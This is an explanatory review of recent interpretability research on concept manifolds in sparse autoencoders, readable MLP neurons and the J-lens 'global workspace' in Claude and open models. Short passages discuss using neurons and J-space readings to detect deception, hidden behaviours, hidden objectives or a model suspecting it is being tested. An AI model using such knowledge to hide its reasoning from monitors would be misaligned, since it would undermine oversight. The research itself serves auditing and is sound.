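Mistral's activations suggest that the model can represent times between the seven days on the circle. When the text said "very late on Monday" or "very early on Monday", the activations shifted towards the next or the previous day. The first plots had shown the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. If a model used only those seven points, seven directions would describe them just as well as a circle.

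### Ages, temperatures and colours

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more shapes of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they wrote a sentence with a gap, such as "They are … years old", filled the gap with a range of values, and recorded the residual stream at layer 19 on the last token. This gave 99 activations for age, 150 for temperature, 420 for days at various times and about 900 for colours, written as hex codes. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the points vary most.

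Ages and temperatures lay in order along a line, and days formed a circle. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a second dimension. Points close together had similar meanings. But the sentences for each concept differed in little besides that concept, so the main directions of variation were bound to reflect it. The plots can't show how prominent these shapes are in ordinary text.

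Next the team tested whether position on a shape affects what the model writes. They sorted the values of a concept into five to ten groups and averaged the activations in each to get a centroid. They took one prompt from the middle of the range and shifted its activation from each centroid to the next in small steps. For temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning" changed smoothly and predictably along the path, so the later layers respond to position.

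Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared a curved path with a straight one, which the previous experiment didn't do. They used the same Llama model, with days, months, letters and ages. They fitted a smooth curve through the centroids, then moved activations from one value to another either along the curve or straight across. The two teams overlap heavily and include many researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire.

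On the circle of days, a straight path between distant days passes close to the centre, where no day lies. Halfway from Wednesday to Saturday, it is only 0.22 from the centre. The model's probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words were sometimes likelier than any single day. The outputs also strayed less from those the model normally produces when the path followed the curve, with a score for days of 0.34, compared with 0.93 along the line. Across the four tasks, the curve did about 2.8 times better on this measure.

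They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, without using the curve in the search. For days, the resulting paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. These results suggest that the curves are not an accident of plotting, at least for concepts with an obvious order.

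### When an SAE captures a shape

To work out what an SAE does with such shapes, Bhalla and colleagues extended the linear representation hypothesis. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, each from a different manifold, and only a few manifolds contribute at a time:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

For a sentence about a hot Wednesday, m₁ might be a point on the circle of days and m₂ a point on the line of temperatures. The manifold version of the hypothesis reduces to the ordinary one if every manifold is a straight ray from zero. The team treat the manifold version as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

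An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of features, S, is enough to rebuild every point on it:

‖m − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the features in S, for every point m on the manifold

The group can contain at most as many features as the dimensions the shape spans, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere or a helix. To capture the days of the week as a circle, the same two features would have to reconstruct all seven days.

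A theorem in the paper gives conditions that guarantee capture. Suppose a shape spans k dimensions and the dictionary contains k features that span the same dimensions. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If μ is less than 1/(2k − 1) and the SAE reconstructs the shape with a small error, then those k features alone can reconstruct it with an error of similar size. This limit on μ, the incoherence condition, prevents similar features from replacing the right ones. For a circle, which spans two dimensions, μ must be below 1/3, and for a shape that spans three, below 1/5.

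The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It assumes that training has found the right k features, which is the difficult part. Features for single days also break the incoherence condition, because neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing strengths. An ordinary encoder can't give a feature a negative strength, so it can't cover a circle centred on zero with only two features.

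An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold usually tiles it, with different features covering different parts. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the parts hardly overlap. For example, there may be one feature for each day of the week. In dilution, several redundant features are active at every point, the set of active features changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group of features accounts for the whole manifold.

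The team produced all three outcomes with artificial data. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and added points from four of them to make each activation. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. With very few active features, the SAEs shattered the shapes across features shared with other shapes. They captured the shapes best with around four active features and diluted them at higher settings. Most of the shapes span two to four dimensions, so even at the best setting, four active features can't have completely captured the four shapes in an activation.

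On Llama itself, the team trained SAEs of five designs with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features, and analysed those that explained more than about 85 per cent of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, choosing the most useful at each step, and measured how much of the shape the selected features could rebuild together. The score kept rising even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the shape spans, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, some features were active for years with a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Such fragments can still be informative, since people write a year as a decade and a final digit.

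### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has split a shape between many features, researchers may be able to find the group afterwards from which features are active together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

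exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the link between two features after allowing for all the others. Features that jointly capture a shape have positive links because they are active together. Features that each represent one day of the week have negative links, because when the "Thursday" feature is active, the others are inactive. Dilution produces both positive and negative links. The method therefore looks for groups of features with strong links of either sign.

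These links clearly separated features for colours, days and temperature in a comparison with three features per group, as did a simpler measure of how often features were active together. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the circles, did not separate the groups clearly. The test was tiny, but the result makes sense because two features that span a circle can be at right angles, and features on opposite sides of it point in nearly opposite directions.

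When applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which represents degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But the team describe grouping features afterwards as a workaround. The results depend on how the SAE happened to divide the shape, and many features respond to a mixture of things, which makes the links between features less clear.

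### Replies on behalf of directions

Bhalla and colleagues themselves partly defend SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its features must jointly preserve their geometry, so the problem may be reading features one at a time. When they compared SAEs of different designs, individual directions matched poorly, but the features' combined activity on a given manifold matched closely. Some of the disagreement between training runs may therefore come from dividing the same shape in different ways. This defence covers only what the SAE reconstructs. The SAEs in the study left up to about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, so they could have missed a subtle shape.

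Chris Olah of Anthropic replied to the discovery of the circles in July 2024. Olah thought people had been using "linear" for two ideas: that each concept is one-dimensional, and that representations add together and grow longer as a concept becomes more intense. The second idea mattered much more to Olah, and a circle is compatible with it. A ray from zero through any point on the circle has a fixed meaning, so a manifold resembles a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. The days in GPT-2 fit this description well. Engels and colleagues found that the representations of days vary most in intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone.

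On this account, a researcher who is only interested in "Thursday" can still use a single direction. But a continuous circle contains infinitely many directions, and none is more basic than the others. So such a concept has no definite number of features, and a larger dictionary can always divide the circle into smaller pieces.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that directions are the basic units. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of directions, and the features occur in enough different combinations, no other set of directions can describe the activations as economically. They also argue that larger SAEs should recover more of the true directions, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per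 cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes. In some cases, a general feature split into narrower ones in a larger SAE and then reappeared in an even larger one.

If Peng and colleagues are right, the single days may be the real units, and the circle may be only the way those seven directions are arranged. The stable features are serious evidence against the idea that SAEs just divide activations arbitrarily, but they don't show whether the model uses a circle or seven separate directions. A "Thursday" feature could reappear in every larger SAE even if the model computes with the whole circle, because the days are common and sit at seven fixed points. The results also come from embedding models, which don't generate text, so they may not apply to models that do.

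Other researchers have tried to design tools that can represent these shapes. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces the block-sparse featuriser, which resembles an SAE but switches small blocks of directions on and off together, so that one block could represent a whole circle. The paper tested it mainly on vision models. Replacing single directions with blocks doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. Jerpelea (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained the tool on artificial manifolds and found that its blocks still tiled them and that some feature splitting remained.

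### Honesty, loyalty and other abstract concepts

None of these experiments tested concepts such as honesty or loyalty. Bhalla and colleagues examined colours, temperature, age, geography, days, years, sentence length, formality and political bias. The last two are the most abstract, and both are scales with two ends. To draw a manifold or steer along it, researchers had to know a concept's values in advance, and usually their order too. There is no agreed scale for loyalty, and it isn't obvious which examples of it should be placed next to each other. The group for scientific imprecision emerged without a list of values, which is more encouraging, but it is only one example.

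Existing work on deception is compatible with a curved shape but doesn't establish one. Luikham's vectors for instructed and unprompted fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.52, or an angle of 59 degrees, which is only slightly wider than the angle between neighbouring days of the week. The vectors could be two points on the same curved shape, or they could represent two separate concepts whose directions overlap. To find out which, researchers would need to test many intermediate cases, such as half-truths, evasions and misleading emphasis. They could then check whether the activations for these cases fall in a consistent order, and whether moving along that order changes the model's behaviour gradually.

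## Individual neurons as readable units

SAE features and fitted curves are descriptions that researchers construct from a model's activations after training. The neurons in a transformer's MLPs are already part of the model, so studying them doesn't require a second network. Researchers mostly stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron a network's most natural computational unit but not a natural unit for human understanding, and turned to SAEs. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that most neurons are readable, and that crude tools and older network designs had made them look less readable than they are. If they are right, the methods caused part of the gap between our concepts and a model's.

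### What a neuron does

In many current language models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them. Let x be the residual stream on one token, after some rescaling, and let g, u and w be vectors that belong to the neuron and stay fixed after training. Then

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the residual stream = a × w

Here a is the neuron's activation. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) acts as a gate that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If g · x is 3, the gate's value is 2.86, so a is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, the gate's value is −0.14, so the same two values of u · x give activations of −0.28 and 0.28.

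The text determines a but can't change w, so the neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of w. Researchers call the positive and negative activations the neuron's two poles and often interpret them separately, because they can occur in different contexts and have opposite effects.

Researchers can label a neuron either by the text that strongly activates it or by what it adds to the residual stream when it is strongly active. Much of the early work used only the first method.

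### How an image model misled the field

The revival began with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had previously studied neurons at OpenAI. The essay returns to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that was the early field's main test case. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that seems to respond to several unrelated things. In the network's last layer, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Superposition seemed to explain why, and it implied that the combination of things sharing a neuron would be nearly arbitrary.

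Cammarata now thinks this explanation was wrong. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026). In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found another influential example, a circuit (a group of connected neurons) that appeared to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But no later neurons use that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

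The essay attributes the messy last layer to the network's design. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that had since become common, keeping its size and training data the same. After this, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also tested superposition more directly by training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that the smallest networks would be the messiest, because a shortage of neurons would force unrelated things together.

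That argument is strong for InceptionV1 but transfers less easily to language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does and so are more likely to compress. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. These suggest that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

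OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons automatically, which Cammarata worked on, found only about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable have all changed since then, so the rise to 90 per cent doesn't show how much of the earlier low figure was due to the tools. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the score, because a neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two interpretable poles. This matters little if researchers keep track of the sign.

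It is harder to say what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks neurons often broaden during training by adding neighbouring cases, which the essay calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but occurred where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

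These explanations are plausible, but a person who looks hard enough can connect almost any two things, so "one job with offshoots" could become a description that fits any neuron. Cammarata accepts that the percentages are a rough guide and depend on the chosen thresholds, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

### Sparsity, description and prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's companion study, offers tests that a neuron can fail. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

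They first tested how many neurons matter at once. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This matters for labelling because strong activations are also the easiest to describe. But a small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to rare concepts, as it can with an SAE.

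Tigges and colleagues next classified neurons by their role in the computation instead of by the topics of the text that activates them. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Others had several, and the researchers say some of these are genuinely polysemantic. Their examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

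In the last set of tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and other tests measured how much those descriptions could predict:

- A judge model that saw only the description could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
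- Using the description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The writing test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised familiar examples would be unlikely to produce a new record. The 95 per cent figure is easier to overrate. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge errs 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, then the neuron would fire in only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge picks out. It is also much easier to tell text that strongly activates a neuron from random text than from near misses, such as an honest mistake when the neuron responds to lies.

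The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

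They also pointed out that Goodfire had left untouched the one expert that is active on every token. When that expert's neurons are counted, the Qwen model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8. When they ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough. These results are consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable, but a person who wanted to read everything that matters to one token in a large model might have to read hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

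### What neurons contribute to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted polysemantic neurons by reading each neuron's fixed output vector w with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which labels a vector with the words it makes the model more likely to say. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

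One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this matters. It fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is good evidence against neurons routinely writing arbitrary mixtures. It doesn't show that each neuron fires for only one reason, since the John neuron fires on two unrelated subjects and still passes this test. The test could also miss a second contribution that has no word, because the J-lens gives its readings in words.

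Shone and Dunlap also examined whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers. Earlier researchers had found that representations seem to change from layer to layer, so a label that was right in layer 10 might have been wrong in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If that holds in other models, researchers can use one set of labels to compare neurons from different layers.

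Facts were still spread across many neurons. Researchers usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model recalls facts by several paths. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could see what each one contributed. Under the pessimistic view, a fact spread over many neurons would have been unreadable as well as hard to remove.

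### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A readable neuron could be useful to safety researchers because, unlike the deception vectors described earlier, it needs no labelled examples. Its g, u and w come from the model's own training.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, they changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

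The weaker result for detection would make sense if a neuron's effect on the output is clearer than what makes it fire. The John neuron, for example, would be a poor way to detect discussion of the Gospels, even though it would be a reasonable way to make a model say "John". A trained classifier also benefits from combining information from the whole activation. Choosing neurons by their descriptions also brings back the problem of names, since somebody still has to decide whether a neuron labelled "dishonesty" is the right one.

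A large enough multiple of a single neuron's output vector can change what a model says it is. The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B by adding or subtracting a large multiple of its output vector and asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be something other than an AI. It said it was a smallpox virus when the vector of one neuron in layer 7 was added. But the added or subtracted vectors were up to 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector at the same layer, so the replies are weak evidence of what these neurons do in normal use.

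### From readable neurons to compound concepts

The John neuron also shows the main weakness in arguing from readable neurons to readable concepts. It adds a name that two very different things share, so the model's concept of the Gospel author must also depend on other neurons and on how the later layers combine them. Likewise, correctly labelled neurons for falsehood, concealment and the user could all be active both when a model deceives its user and when it summarises a trial in which someone deceived a user. An auditor couldn't tell who is deceiving whom just from which neurons are active.

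Combining neurons brings superposition back in the residual stream. Qwen3-8B's neurons have 442,368 output vectors in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 108 per dimension, so the vectors have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs it much more and having it everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If each neuron did several separate jobs, one would expect more active parts than neurons.

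On this view, each neuron could have a clear meaning while the connections between neurons were hard to read. Leaving out the rescaling, the direct effect of an earlier neuron on a later one's gate depends on

g(later) · w(earlier)

In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016, so almost every neuron has some connection to almost every later one, whether or not the connection is useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call the useless or harmful connections interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Some are large enough to look important even though the units they connect are never active together. Anthropic researchers had already seen many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

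Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic, because each one contributes to several features depending on context. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent figure. The John neuron, for example, adds only one thing at a time, but that thing contributes to at least two larger concepts.

Defenders of neurons answer that researchers should study circuits, and that readable neurons make this easier. In this approach, a compound concept is a pattern of connections that researchers can trace and test, so it doesn't need a unit of its own. The best support comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. The paper also traces a circuit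 from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin.

In the second circuit, readable parts together explain a result that no single part contains. Researchers could recognise this circuit because they already knew the correct answer and the intermediate step, but they have not agreed on the steps involved in deception. Cammarata, too, considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

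Other researchers doubted in October that the essay had changed much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings were understood. Goodfire's measurements, published three weeks later, are a partial answer to Potts. They don't conflict with Hilton's estimate, because a researcher could label nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain most of what the neurons compute together. It's also unclear how far the results apply to the most capable closed models. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the work should transfer, but notes that outsiders can't check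 models whose architectures are secret.

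## Concepts a model can put into a word, and the rest of their representation

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to work out that their puzzling neuron adds "John". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who devised the lens, use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to argue more broadly that a model reasons with a small set of representations that it is ready to put into words. On this view, the model can name and reason with only part of its representation of France. That part is a small share of the vector that researchers would normally compute for "France", which raises the question of what the rest is.

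### From an activation to a list of words

The J-lens measures how slightly increasing each number in an earlier activation would change the numbers in the model's final layer. A table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of earlier and final numbers, is called a Jacobian.

A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes two things: what an activation generally disposes the model to say, and what this particular text does with it. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over a thousand passages of 128 tokens. Within each passage, they include an activation's effect on its own token and on all later ones:

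J = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later token) / ∂h(this layer, this token)

This gives one square matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation h by J approximates what the remaining layers would do to it. The model's own output step, a matrix W with one row for each token in its vocabulary, then gives every token a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting these gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output now or later.

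An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output step directly to the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the output step uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "legs", and the later layers usually swap the two numbers. For the activation (1, 3), the J-lens makes the swap and scores "spider" 3 and "legs" 1. The logit lens wrongly reverses these scores, because it applies the output step as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer.

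That assumption works well in late layers, where the two lenses agree. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) shows how they differ in the earlier layers of a 34-layer Gemma model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it.

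A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to predict the model's next token. It does this better than the other two methods at every depth, and the J-lens does worst through most of the network. But the tuned lens tends to give the answer and miss the steps before it. When a question needed an unspoken step, deleting the J-lens vector for that step changed the output about twice as much as deleting the equivalent vector from either of the other lenses.

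### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation. Defining the J-space as the span of these vectors would therefore make it the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues instead define it to include only sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients.

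With three J-lens vectors in two dimensions and a limit of one vector at a time, the J-space would be three rays starting from zero. These rays would not form a subspace, because adding points from two different rays usually gives a point on none of the three. When the limit is 25, each choice of 25 vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is all of these cones together. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in any of the cones, and subtracting it leaves the remainder.

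The limit of 25 is partly a convention, but it has some basis in measurement. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding another J-lens vector to a reconstruction that already has about 25 typically improves it no more than adding a random direction would. At that point, the J-space part explains at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions explain. Hugging Face warns against reading this as a tenth of the model's dimensions or information. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces almost nothing that makes sense.

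### Splitting a concept vector

To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors in much the usual way. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector with 16 J-lens vectors. A median of 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance lay in the J-space.

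Variance goes with the square of length, so the J-space part is less tiny than it sounds. The two parts are at right angles, or very nearly, and for a concept vector of length 1 and a share of 6.5 per cent, this gives

length of the J-space part = √0.065 ≈ 0.25

length of the remainder = √0.935 ≈ 0.97

The J-space part is therefore about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

The researchers tested which part of a concept vector determines what the model reports. In one trial, they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, and it chose soccer. When they removed the "soccer" vector and added an equal amount of "rugby", it answered "rugby". They repeated this with other categories and with each part of the concept vectors, rescaling every change to the same size. They counted a swap as successful if the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers.

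| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5 per cent seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers might compute the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, and the model might then report it from there. To block this route, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run at every token and layer. The remainder's effect then fell to zero.

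Rescaling helps the J-space part, since the remainder is naturally almost four times as long, but a second experiment suggests that rescaling doesn't explain the gap. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have injected a thought into its activations, and asked what the thought was. The J-space part of a concept vector produced correct reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

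Both experiments are somewhat circular. J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make a model more likely to output certain words, so one would expect them to control which word it outputs. Testing the claim about reasoning requires a task in which the model uses a concept without outputting the word for it.

### Reasoning with an unspoken word

In one such test, Sonnet had to complete a sentence stating how many legs a web-spinning animal has. It first has to identify the animal as a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

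Gurnee and colleagues repeated the split on 90 questions of this kind. They built a vector for each unspoken step from prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it. The J-space part, now made from 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it produced the new answer 61 per cent of the time, about the same as swapping pure J-lens vectors (60 per cent). Swapping the remainder worked 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent of the time when the J-space was clamped.

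This is better evidence for the view, though the results are less lopsided than those for verbal report. The "spider" vector might contain a little of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the step before it has the answer.

Arithmetic is another example. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, Sonnet's most likely answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70, which is 63 + 7. The answers differed because the model had different steps left to do. The J-space also contained "doubled", and swapping that for "tripled" gave 70 as well. But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside the J-space.

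If a J-lens vector stands for a concept, the model should also be able to use it in different tasks. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps failed most often where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "three" may not align with the vector for the token "three".

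### Concepts in use without a name

A model can use some information without its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. Sonnet then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" was visible through the J-lens in all of these tasks, but only some of them depended on it.

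In other cases, the word for a concept appears only when the model is asked about it. When Sonnet predicted the next word of a passage set in the past, its prediction fitted the tense, but "past" was absent from the top of the J-lens lists. It appeared when the researchers asked when the events took place. Similarly, Sonnet supplied "unacceptable" where a passage called for an adjective, but "adjective" appeared only when the model was asked about the part of speech. Sonnet can also break lines at a regular width without any number appearing. When asked how long the line was, it answered 46, and number words then appeared at 20 positions.

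Gurnee and colleagues also built probes for properties such as tense and programming language, then removed the J-space part of each probe. When they told the model to imagine a different property, for example that some JavaScript was Python, the property's name rose in the J-lens list but the probe's reading barely changed. A real sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. The model evidently has a representation of past tense that is largely separate from the word "past", and a researcher who searched only the J-space would miss it.

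To see what the J-space does overall, the researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

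Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. The evidence is mixed, because deleting the J-space also lowered performance on trivia questions. The researchers describe the tasks that need the J-space as flexible and the others as automatic, but they admit that they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. The deletion harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote down intermediate steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold those steps in its J-space.

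### What the remainder might contain

The J-space part carries most of a concept's influence on what the model reports and on the multi-step reasoning in these tests, so for some purposes it may matter more than the rest of the representation. It is a reasonable place to look first for what a model is silently considering, such as whether it has a hidden objective or suspects it is being tested.

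A word can identify a concept without describing it. The remainder of the representation must carry some information about the concept, because swapping it changed 28 per cent of the two-step answers before the researchers clamped the J-space. Later layers could have recovered the right word only if the remainder, or J-space content that the split missed, pointed to it. The remainder may also hold whatever the model needs to write fluent Spanish or keep to the past tense. Researchers could test this more directly by swapping only the remainder of the "Spanish" vector and checking whether the model continued in French.

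In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the words the J-lens ranks highest and the information a probe can extract. They studied two open models navigating grid mazes, and used the J-lens to find the tokens where direction words scored highest. At those tokens, a linear probe predicted the next move of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with 80 per cent balanced accuracy, against 25 per cent for guessing. Choosging whichever of the four moves the J-lens ranked highest gave only 27 per cent at the same layer. For a Qwen model, the figures were 50 and 33 per cent. The J-lens was therefore good at locating the information, but not at reading it. Dimofte and colleagues do not claim that the models use the information the probes found.

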